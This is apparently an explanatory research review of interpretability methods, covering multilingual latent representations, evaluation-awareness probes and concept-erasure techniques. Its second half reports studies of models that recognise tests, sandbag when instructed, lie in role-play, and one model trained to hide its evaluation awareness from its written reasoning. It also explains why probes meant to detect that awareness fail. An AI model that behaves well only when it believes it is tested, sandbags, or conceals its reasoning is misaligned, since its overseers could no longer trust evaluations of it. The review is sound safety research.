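A lens can only output tokens, so an English token in a middle layer has at least three possible explanations. One is that the model translated the text into English, which I call an English pivot.

The activation may instead hold a language-neutral concept whose nearest tokens happen to be English, because most of the training text was English. Or there may be an English default, meaning that every activation in those layers contains a component, like m in the invented example, that favours English tokens whatever the text is about.

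Function words help to detect a default language because they say little about the topic. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the probability that the logit lens gives to function words found only in English. With English as the source language and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, this total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability on Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. Patching experiments, which intervene on the model, gave a similar order of onsets. Some of the probability on English words may come from the English source text, so the same measurement between two other languages would be stronger evidence of a default.

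This is consistent with the finding that function words seldom pass through English. Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of the specific word the model was about to write, whereas a default raises English function words in general.

The default can be a language other than English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the logit lens to the start of models' reasoning and finds many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3 and, from the early layers onwards, mostly Japanese tokens in CAT-Thinking.

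The answer also depends on the tool. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture to the same activations. The Gaussian mixture models each language's activations as a cluster and estimates which cluster a new activation belongs to. The logit lens gave English substantially more probability than the other two methods did. In Llama-3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the layers, it still strongly indicated English when the mixture already assigned more probability to the language of the task.

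Each method has its own bias. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, so it tends to replace an intermediate language with the language of the output, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clouds come from activations on texts in each language, which favours the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is right, since nobody can observe the "latent language" directly. In the most multilingual of the models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the methods agreed more closely that English played a small part.

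### Changing language and concept separately

Activation patching avoids the vocabulary problem because it measures the model's final output. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama-2-7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. In their example, the first prompt is a request to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second is a request to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

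| Layer of the copied activation | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying activations between layers 12 and 16 changes the language but not the concept, so the output language is present at the last position several layers before the concept is. Copying activations from the position of the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones, instead made the model produce "book" in Chinese, which changes the concept but not the language.

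Their main test used averages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part, averaging over k languages gives

z_C + (z_1 + … + z_k) / k,

which leaves the concept intact. If each language has its own entangled version of the concept, the average should be a confusing mixture. Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for one concept over five pairs of input and output languages, none of which included English, and inserted the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts with the languages fixed didn't help, so the gain came from mixing languages. They found the same improvement in five other models, including one that its developers had trained specifically to be multilingual.

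The averaging test rules out a separate concept for each language, at least for the simple words in the study, most of which are easy to picture. The model could still be using an English pivot, because if it turned "Buch", "libro" and "книга" into the same English-like representation, their average would also be intact. The gain does support the objection to the steering result, since it suggests that a concept vector from a single language contains noise that averaging removes.

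In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) extend the separation to whole sentences. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. They found the heads that carry the target language by giving the model example translations in a mixture of languages and restoring one head at a time to its normal activity. They found the heads that carry meaning by replacing the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. The two sets barely overlapped: in Gemma-3-12B, 13% of the heads in the top 5% of either set were in both (a Jaccard index of 0.13). Disabling the language heads made the model lose the target language. But all 20 translation directions had English on one side, so these results can't show whether a translation from Hindi to Japanese would pass through English.

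### Changing the text used to fit the lens

The language of the texts used to fit a J-lens can also affect what it shows. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changed only that language, fitting one J-lens to 100 English texts and another to 100 Chinese texts, and applied both to the same activations. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens ranked "London" first at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 (London) first.

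Across 80 prompts, the two lenses disagreed about the top token in 51% to 80% of cases in Qwen, depending on the layer, and in 64% to 100% in Ministral-3-8B. Lenses fitted to different texts in the same language disagreed in only 1% to 10% of cases in Ministral, so chance differences between the samples can't explain the gap. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This switch was less common when each lens was fitted to 300 texts, but the disagreement about individual tokens hardly changed.

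A likely reason is that the J-lens averages over its fitting texts. Strengthening the concept of London makes the later layers more likely to produce "London" in an English document and 伦敦 in a Chinese one. The concept that the lens shows may therefore come from the activation, and its language from the fitting texts.

To test whether the lenses agree beneath the tokens, He and colleagues broke the token vectors into shared parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions in a large common set, expresses the unembedding vector of token v as

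w_v = μ + Σ z_vi d_i + r_v.

Here μ is the average token vector, the d_i are the shared directions or "features", z_vi is the weight of feature i in token v, and r_v is the unexplained remainder. Each feature then makes a measurable contribution to a token's score. The same feature dominated the scores of "London" and 伦敦, although they are separate tokens. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens, the same feature dominated both scores in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. The full lists of contributions in those Qwen cases had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with less than 0.10 for pairs of different concepts, so the agreement is specific to the concept rather than produced by a feature that dominates every score.

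Anthropic's global workspace paper treated English J-lens tokens on a Chinese prompt as evidence that the intermediate computation was in English. The refitting experiment removes most of the support for that inference. It is less directly relevant to Wendler's and Schut's results, which come from the logit lens, because that lens uses the model's own output step and is not fitted to any texts.

Those earlier results show that middle-layer activations often favour English tokens over their translations, especially in models trained mainly on English. The steering experiment shows that English is a good source of concept vectors, and the patching experiments show that a model can change the language of a simple concept without changing the concept. All of this is consistent with either a concept space biased towards English or language-neutral concepts with English as the default language.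 The model may still be translating literally into English, but none of these experiments requires that explanation.

### Chinese tokens for English text

The reverse happens in Qwen, where a J-lens often returns Chinese tokens for English text. Researchers studying Qwen3.6-27B noticed that some of these tokens describe how the model is processing a text instead of what the text is about, and called them "meta-tokens". The token 什么意思 ("what does this mean") appeared on puns, poems and other ambiguous lines. It largely disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:", which settles the ambiguity. Another token, 大概率 ("most likely"), appeared before hedged answers.

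The researchers fitted their lens mainly to the Pile, a largely English corpus, so the language of the fitting texts doesn't determine every token the lens shows. They say Chinese tokens appear because Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for phrases that take several tokens in English. On this account, the Chinese tokens needn't mean that the model is thinking in Chinese.

Steering against these tokens provides evidence that they are causal. Subtracting the vectors for 什么意思 and similar phrases made Qwen miss jokes. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning "is hard to beat", it explained the health benefits of eggs. Random controls had little or no effect. Suppressing 大概率 made the model commit to one answer more often. But merely removing the projection on the vectors for the ambiguity tokens generally had no effect, perhaps because these vectors only approximate the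 direction the model uses.

A token can be informative even when its vector isn't causal. For example, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared when Qwen computed least common multiples, but the token's vector had no causal effect. The researchers then built directions for particular divisors from average activations. Swapping the direction for 9 with the one for 3 changed the answer for 27 and 90 from 270 to 810, which is what 27 × 90 / gcd gives when the divisor is 3 instead of 9.

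The steering results don't separate the effect of the phrase 什么意思 from the effect of Chinese in general. Subtracting the phrase's vector also subtracts whatever component Chinese tokens share, and a random control usually contains little of that component. It would be surprising if a general Chinese component helped Qwen recognise English puns, but steering against an unrelated Chinese phrase would show whether it does.

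Some evidence suggests that shared components differ in size between languages. Ferreira da Silva, an interpretability researcher, needed pairs of nearly perpendicular J-lens vectors in Qwen3.6-27B. He got 100 pairs from 1,200 single-token Chinese words. Among English tokens, only one pair had a cosine below 0.1, so he had to raise the limit to 0.25. He writes that he isn't sure why.

A large component shared by English tokens would explain the asymmetry. If each vector has length 1 and the shared component makes up a fraction s of its squared length, the cosine between two tokens is s plus the inner product of their remaining parts. With s = 0.3, a cosine below 0.1 requires that inner product to be below −0.2, which is rare in a space with thousands of dimensions. With s = 0.05, most unrelated pairs would have a cosine below 0.1. However, the English and Chinese words may also differ in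 frequency or in how related their meanings are. Repeating the count with a lens fitted to Chinese text would show whether the asymmetry comes from the fitting.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Language can also affect directions built from labelled examples. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied the "Assistant Axis", which is the average activation when a model answers as its usual self minus the average when it plays a character such as a pirate or a soldier. Earlier researchers had extracted this difference of means only in English.

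 The researchers translated the same prompts and extracted a separate axis in each of 31 languages from Qwen3-32B.

The cosine between a language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. The cosine tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive (rank correlation 0.774). Chinese was an exception, with a large share but a cosine of only 0.621.

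A constant language offset cancels here too, so it can't produce these differences. Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation between runs | Repeat the extraction | Cosine of 0.969 between two English axes, 0.886 between two Swahili axes |
| Fewer usable role-playing answers in rarer languages | Use all answers, without filtering | Correlation with web share still 0.774 |
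| Distance from English vocabulary | Include it in a regression with web share | Only web share remains significant |
| Splitting into more tokens | Include tokens per character in the regression | Both remain significant |

The repeated runs allow a rough correction for noise. If English and Swahili had the same true axis and the errors in each run were independent, the expected cosine between their measured axes would be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. The observed cosine is far lower, at 0.378. Dividing it by 0.93 gives an estimate of 0.41 for the noise-free cosine. This doesn't correct for faults in the translations, which a language model produced and no human checked. The cosines also depend on the extraction method. A different method gave average cosines with English of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.71 for languages with high, medium and low web shares, compared with 0.85, 0.78 and 0.58 for the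 Assistant Axis.

In a behavioural test, the researchers steered the model away from the assistant while it answered harmful requests in nine languages. Steering along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful assistance by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did. The difference between the axes therefore has a small but consistent effect on behaviour.

Reading the axes through a J-lens gives a misleading impression of their language. In 30 of the 31 languages, the token vector that best matched the assistant end was an English plural such as "recommendations" or "policies". At the role-playing end, most axes had Chinese words such as those for "eternal" and "forever", but the Chinese axis had "really", "maybe" and "guys". The German word "Erotische" was in the top ten for 28 languages, which is hard to connect with role-playing. These lists can't show whether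 the role-playing end has a literary component, a language component or both.

The study's other main finding is more vulnerable to a language offset. Yoo and colleagues projected the model's usual state in each language on the English axis and found that it lay further from the assistant end in languages with a smaller web share (rank correlation 0.831). They suggest that the model is closer to role-playing in those languages. But they projected a single average, so the language offset does not cancel out. If the Swahili offset has a negative projection on the English axis, it shifts every Swahili activation towards the role-playing end, even when the text has nothing to do with role-playing, such as a recipe.

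The offset probably isn't the whole explanation. The distance between a language's usual and role-playing states, measured along the English axis, equals the length of that language's own axis times the cosine between the two axes. Both the length and the cosine tend to be smaller for languages with a smaller share of the web, and an offset changes neither.

One could separate the persona's effect from the language's by projecting ordinary translated text onto the same axis and subtracting the result. The numbers below are invented.

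| Average projection on the English axis | English | Swahili, if language explains the shift | Swahili, if the assistant state is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answers | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| The same encyclopaedia passages in each language | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| Difference | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The usual answers give 20 for Swahili whether the whole language has moved along the axis or the assistant has moved within the language. The encyclopaedia passages are needed to tell which has happened.

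## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect awareness or the format of a test?

A text's format can dominate a probe as easily as its language can. This is a problem for research on evaluation awareness, because tests and ordinary requests usually look different. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. It might also deliberately answer badly to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

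The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises a test is to ask it, but the question may give the model the idea. Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, but models don't write down everything they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only those remarks would have made the newer model look less aware of tests. A probe seems to avoid both problems, since it needs only the model's activations.

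### The original probe

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of recognition in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They built six training sets and computed a difference of means for each set at each layer, which gave 480 probes.

Their preferred probe came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options "Yes" and "No". They filled in the letter for "Yes" and recorded the activation at that letter, did the same for "No", then subtracted one average from the other. Each letter stood for each answer equally often, so the effect of the letter itself cancelled out. The two versions of a question are identical up to the answer, so the training contrast contains no difference in format. But if "Yes" meant a test in most of the questions,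 the direction also includes the difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

Nguyen and colleagues scored each new prompt by averaging its projections on the probe over all tokens. They used 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each one as testing or deployment (ordinary use). The preferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and wasn't exploiting a spurious correlation. However, they chose the best layer and the classification threshold on this same dataset, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on fresh data.

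The probe also generalised to other prompts, separating benchmark questions in mathematics and science from user requests and instructions in the WildChat and Alpaca collections. Nguyen and colleagues then applied it to four sets of deception tests. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94% of those about sandbagging, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set of short scenarios called AI Liar. The researchers took this as a sign that many deception tests look artificial to models. All 1,494 insider-trading prompts concern the same automated stock trader, however, so they amount to far fewer than 1,494 independent cases.

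Another of the six probes casts doubt on this interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on questions about whether factual statements were true, such as "Cells are the complex units of life". These questions have nothing to do with recognising a test, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 0.795, only 0.021 below the preferred one. Random directions are a weaker control, because a direction computed from real activations is much more likely to overlap with the large features that distinguish one kind of text from another.

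The preferred probe also had little effect when the researchers used it to steer the model. They told Llama to sandbag on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a note that the model was now deployed and needn't worry about being shut down recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't use its representation of evaluation to sandbag on these questions, but the result would look the same if the probe had found a different feature.

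### How test prompts differ from user prompts

A typical item from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, describes how many clips Natalia sold to her friends in April and May and asks for the total. A typical item from Alpaca is "Generate a poem with 10 lines." Only the first is a test, but the two also differ in topic, length, tone and whether there is a single right answer. A probe could separate them using any of these differences.

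When Nguyen and colleagues inspected individual prompts, they saw signs that the probe was responding to format. Prompts that scored as test-like often contained more structured or formatted text. The user requests that the probe misclassified as tests included puzzles about lists of numbers, which resemble benchmark questions.

Length and special characters capture only a small part of format. Noël's main finding is that a probe's score follows the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël also trained a classifier only on word counts from the Situational Awareness prompts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it hadn't seen. Words like "choice" and "choices" pointed to the testing class, and words like "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. This classifier had the advantage of training on the labels, so its score doesn't show which features Nguyen's probe relied on. But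 it shows that a method can score far above 0.816 on this dataset without any information about what the model recognises.

### Crossing format with purpose

If format and purpose always change together, no analysis of the probe scores can separate their effects. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, therefore assembled prompts for all four combinations of format and purpose.

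| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 produced the rewritten requests. It first sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they required, because many requests can't sensibly become exam questions. Devbunova instructed it to preserve the task and not to mention an evaluation. The raw ShareGPT messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so she sampled them to match the benchmark lengths. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind for the main comparison.

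Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary ShareGPT messages, so format and purpose varied together in its training data. The paired probe trained on all four kinds of prompt.

| Share classified as evaluation, layer 24 | Standard probe | Paired probe |
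|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

At layer 24, the standard probe labelled nearly every prompt in benchmark format "evaluation" and none of the free-form prompts. Results were similar at the other layers Devbunova lists, from 8 to 31, where the probe classified between 94.3% and 94.6% of rewritten user messages as evaluation.

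Further rewrites separated the effects of layout and tone. When DeepSeek made the user messages formal and academic but kept their structure, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, compared with 88% to 91% of messages that were both formal and in benchmark format. The standard probe's mistakes therefore come from the layout rather than a formal tone.

Devbunova also found that DeepSeek had filled in an answer in some of the rewrites. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as evaluation from between 55% and 70% to about 95%. The leaked answers had therefore reduced the measured effect, rather than producing it by making the prompts look unusual.

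### What the partial control leaves open

Devbunova describes her control of format as partial, and some of the prompts are approximations. She used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, which leaves out the reasoning question that makes it a test. A model given only that line may have no way to recognise a test. The standard probe's 0% on these prompts could therefore correctly reflect a lack of awareness in the model, even though the prompts are labelled "evaluation".

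The rewritten requests have the opposite problem, because a model could reasonably take a question with four lettered options for an exam question even if it came from a real user. Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, but awareness concerns what the model concludes from it. The 94.5% shows that the standard probe doesn't track a prompt's origin, but not whether the probe responds to the layout directly or to a belief that the model forms because of the layout. If the model forms such a belief, format is part of how it recognises a test and not merely a confound.

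The study also doesn't test Nguyen's probe. It uses a smaller model, a different training method, and the last token instead of an average over all tokens. Using the last token probably makes format especially easy to detect, because a multiple-choice question ends with an answer option and a chat message rarely does. Most importantly, the training pairs for Nguyen's preferred probe didn't differ in format, so the objection applies more directly to the data Nguyen and colleagues used to choose and validate the probe.

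The success of the paired probe is harder to interpret than it looks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes paired training as recovering a genuine signal of context. But every evaluation prompt in the training data comes from a benchmark or MuTual, and every deployment prompt starts out in ShareGPT. A probe could learn to recognise these sources. Suppose the activations record benchmark format, the style of MuTual and the style of DeepSeek's rewrites, each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A probe could then compute

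score = 2 × (benchmark format) + 4 × (MuTual style) − 4 × (DeepSeek style) − 1

and classify a prompt as evaluation if the score is positive.

| Prompt | Calculation | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 2 − 1 | 1 | evaluation |
| MuTual line | 4 − 1 | 3 | evaluation |
| ShareGPT message | −1 | −1 | deployment |
| Rewritten ShareGPT message | 2 − 4 − 1 | −3 | deployment |

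This invented probe gets all four kinds right without any information about purpose. Devbunova held back 20% of the data for testing, but the test data came from the same four sources, so the probe would pass that test too. A stronger test would leave one source out of training.

Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from the safety tests AdvBench and HarmBench, which neither probe had trained on. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment. If "evaluation" refers to where a prompt comes from, the paired probe was wrong on all 920. If it refers to what the model believes, the probe could be right, because a harmful request may look like one from a real user. But under that meaning, the paired probe's 100% on MuTual is suspicious, since a single line of conversation gives a model little reason to suspect a test. Neither meaning easily fits both results. The probe would produce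 both if it had learned to recognise the sources in its training data.

### Rewriting tests to look like ordinary use

A probe would be more convincing if its score predicted how models behave. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, using Nguyen's preferred probe. They used 371 role-playing prompts that give the model a character and a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times in the style of an ordinary user, and the researchers kept the version that the probe scored as most like deployment, or the original if no version scored higher. They gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models. Other language models judged whether each answer was honest, deceptive or a refusal, and their judgements agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500.

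The rewriting raised the share of prompts above the deployment threshold from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes to the sentences raised it only to 15.1%. The result is also some evidence that Nguyen's probe responds to more than layout, because almost three quarters of the prompts still scored as test-like after Claude had removed labels and formatting and the researchers had picked the best of seven attempts. The remaining signal could come from the subject matter, since the rewritten prompts were still about lying.

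The change in behaviour was larger. Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Deception fell most in Llama 3.3 70B, by 39 points, and almost not at all in GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest model. Models also tended to switch away from deception more often on prompts whose probe score had risen more. The models lied more when the prompt looked like a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

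However, the rewrites changed the task as well as the format. One original prompt asked Claude Opus 4.1 to play an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame. When a manager asked what went wrong, Claude blamed technical problems, which counted as deceptive. In the rewritten version, a user described the same situation in the first person and asked for advice on what to tell the manager. Claude advised the user to take responsibility, which counted as honest.

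A model that plays characters on request and gives honest advice on request would show this shift even if it had no concept of a test. Claude Opus 4.1's totals fit that explanation, since its honest answers rose from 24 to 141 out of 371 and its deceptive ones fell from 205 to 97, while refusals hardly changed. The correlation with the probe score doesn't rule it out, because a rewrite that turns role-play more completely into a request for advice could both raise the probe score and change the behaviour. Changing random sentences doesn't control for this either, since it leaves the model playing a character. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to ask for the same advice in the layout of a test, or keep the role-play and change only the layout.

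### Lens evidence from staged scenarios

The J-lens offers a different kind of evidence because it does not require examples of tests and ordinary use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in the lens's output while Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes a staged scenario. Suppressing the corresponding representations can make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise would not have.

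The suppression result is more informative than a probe's accuracy because it connects a representation to behaviour. The words also look less like a response to layout than "choice" or "question" would, but they don't refer specifically to testing. The same paper reports that the model internally represents its responses as fictional when it plays a character other than Claude. Sonnet may therefore treat a staged scenario as a story without concluding that anyone is testing it.

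The difference between recognising a test and recognising fiction matters less for safety than for the claim about evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it thinks a situation is invented may behave differently when the situation is real, whether or not it suspects a test. To show that "fictional" reflects recognition of a test, researchers would have to compare staged evaluations with similar stories that aren't tests.

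### A model that marks the tests it recognises

None of these studies has an independent record of which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one with a model organism, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to leave both the sign and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. In the main experiments, they told the model before each conversation that it belonged to this family, and labelled each prompt by whether the answer contained §.

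The researchers checked the sign by adding statements about the situation to the instruction.

| Share of answers with § | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" | "Deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| SG-Bench, multiple-choice safety questions | 18.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
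| WildChat, user requests | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

Changing the statements could change the result for the same question, so § isn't only a response to the question's format. The SG-Bench figures show that a multiple-choice layout alone didn't reliably produce it either. But when no statement established whether the model was being evaluated, it marked nearly every exam question and few harmful requests. Telling the model that it was deployed barely affected its answers to exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

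The sign also matched what Qwen wrote in its reasoning before the extra training. It remarked that a prompt looked like a test question in 34.5% of the MMLU cases examined, but in only 0.5% of the HarmBench cases. Across 3,176 prompts, § correlated moderately with such remarks (a rank correlation of 0.42) and slightly negatively with remarks about the intention behind an evaluation (−0.09). The organism therefore mainly captures one kind of awareness, the recognition of exam-like questions.

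The training method limits how reliable § is as a ground-truth label. For the last stage, Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark prompts on which § had appeared and WildChat prompts on which it hadn't, then trained the model to prefer answers that followed this pattern. This may have tied § more closely to the style of benchmarks, which would build some of the original confound into the label.

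### Predicting the mark from activations

Donnelly and colleagues next tested whether interpretability methods could predict § from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They fitted every method to the original Qwen, so none could learn what § meant. They also computed a separate AUC (also called AUROC) for each set of prompts, so a method couldn't score well merely by distinguishing benchmarks from user requests.

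Their J-lens scores compared the probability that the lens gives to words about evaluation with the probability it gives to other words. In its simplest form, such a score is

D = log P(evaluation words) − log P(deployment words).

The lens's probabilities come from a softmax, which divides every token's term by the same total. That total cancels in D, and so does any component that raises the scores of all words on both lists equally. The probability of evaluation words alone falls whenever unrelated words become more likely. Donnelly and colleagues also tried subtracting the score of a control list from the raw score, which guards against the same problem. If a prompt's exam-like layout produces a component that specifically favours words like "test", none of these subtractions removes it.

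The best J-lens score used a difference of this kind with an extended word list. The table gives its AUC and those of other methods just before the model starts to reason. The activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer, in words, questions about an activation.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH-16, a probe from prompts that state the context | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
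| EA-MM, a probe from reasoning that mentions tests | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| J-lens, Anthropic's word list | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| J-lens, extended word list | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The results for BBH, a set of reasoning problems, are misleading. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts § with an AUC of 0.973. TH-16 scored 0.931 on BBH and slightly below 0.5 on everything else, so it probably picked up a difference in wording. At the start of the model's reasoning, TH-16's AUC on BBH was only 0.427. Without BBH, the median falls from 0.661 to 0.527 for EA-MM and from 0.717 to 0.657 for the best J-lens score.

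Even 0.657 may be too high, because the extended list had the best of 22 J-lens scores. The activation oracle results give an idea of how much picking the best score can matter. Donnelly and colleagues ran the same procedure with the oracle's special training switched off. The version of the question that had worked best for the oracle gave a median AUC of 0.362, but the best of 18 versions gave 0.580. The oracle's own 0.632 is therefore a smaller improvement than it first appears.

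TH-16 couldn't predict the sign, but steering along it changed how often the sign appeared. Steering towards evaluation raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can evidently influence whether the model treats a prompt as a test even if the model's own judgements don't vary along that direction. This is also a warning for current research, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probes for six open models using a method from the same earlier study as TH-16.

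Evidence that doesn't depend on probes already shows that models recognise some tests. The original Qwen's reasoning identifies some prompts as tests, and the organism's use of § responds to explicit statements about evaluation. Researchers still lack a probe that reliably shows whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. Devbunova's results suggest that a probe trained to separate benchmarks from chat mostly measures how much a prompt looks like a benchmark. A low score on a realistic, free-form test would then provide little reassurance, because the model might have recognised the test from its content.

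## What does removing the direction prove?

If a researcher suspects that a probe detects format instead of awareness, she can remove the format direction and check whether the probe still gives its result, or whether the model still behaves as it did. One result doesn't establish the other, because either the probe or the model can depend on a direction that the other uses little or not at all.

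### Changing the probe or changing the activations

Let u be the suspect direction, written as a unit vector. Ablating it means replacing each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

which has no projection on u. Orthogonalising a probe w leaves the activations alone and changes the weights:

w′ = w − (w · u)u.

For a fixed linear readout, both operations give the same score:

w′ · h = w · h − (w · u)(u · h) = w · h′.

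The same is true of a lens's ranking, because a lens acts as one fixed linear probe per token. A researcher can therefore check whether a published score depends on u using only the probe and the recorded activations.

The two operations are not equivalent when she trains a new probe on the altered activations, because the new probe can use information that the old one ignored. They also differ when the rest of the model runs on h′, because later layers transform activations nonlinearly. Those layers may also write the direction back, which is why some studies ablate it at every layer.

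Setting a projection to zero can also damage the model. In the experiment on massive activations, setting them to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B's predictions, but setting them to their average values left the predictions intact. A researcher can instead set the projection to its average by subtracting only ((h − μ) · u)u, where μ is the average activation. Using the average rather than zero shifts all of a fixed probe's scores equally, but it can change the result of an experiment on a running model.

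### Removing everything a linear probe can find

A feature such as language may occupy more than one direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this case. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors the classifier maps to zero. She repeats both steps on the projected activations until a new classifier does no better than chance. Multiplying the projections together gives one matrix that does the whole removal.

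In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to erase a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations, then measured how the model's word predictions changed. They found that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read accurately.

INLP can take dozens of rounds, and every round deletes something. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a shorter way by proving when a linear classifier must fail. No linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. Their method, also called LEACE, does this in one step while changing the activations as little as possible:

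r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the overall average μ from h, then multiplies by the whitening matrix W, which stretches and rotates the data until it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting that part from h gives every class the same average.

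With two classes, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each activation moves only along δ. How far it moves depends on δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), which is its score under Fisher's linear discriminant. So a label with two values requires the removal of only one direction.

Plain ablation of δ also makes the two averages equal, but it generally changes the activations more. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same when the activations are white and have an average of zero, but activations with a dominant direction are far from white. A newly trained linear probe without regularisation would perform the same after either method, since both delete δ. However, the model's later layers receive different activations and may respond differently.

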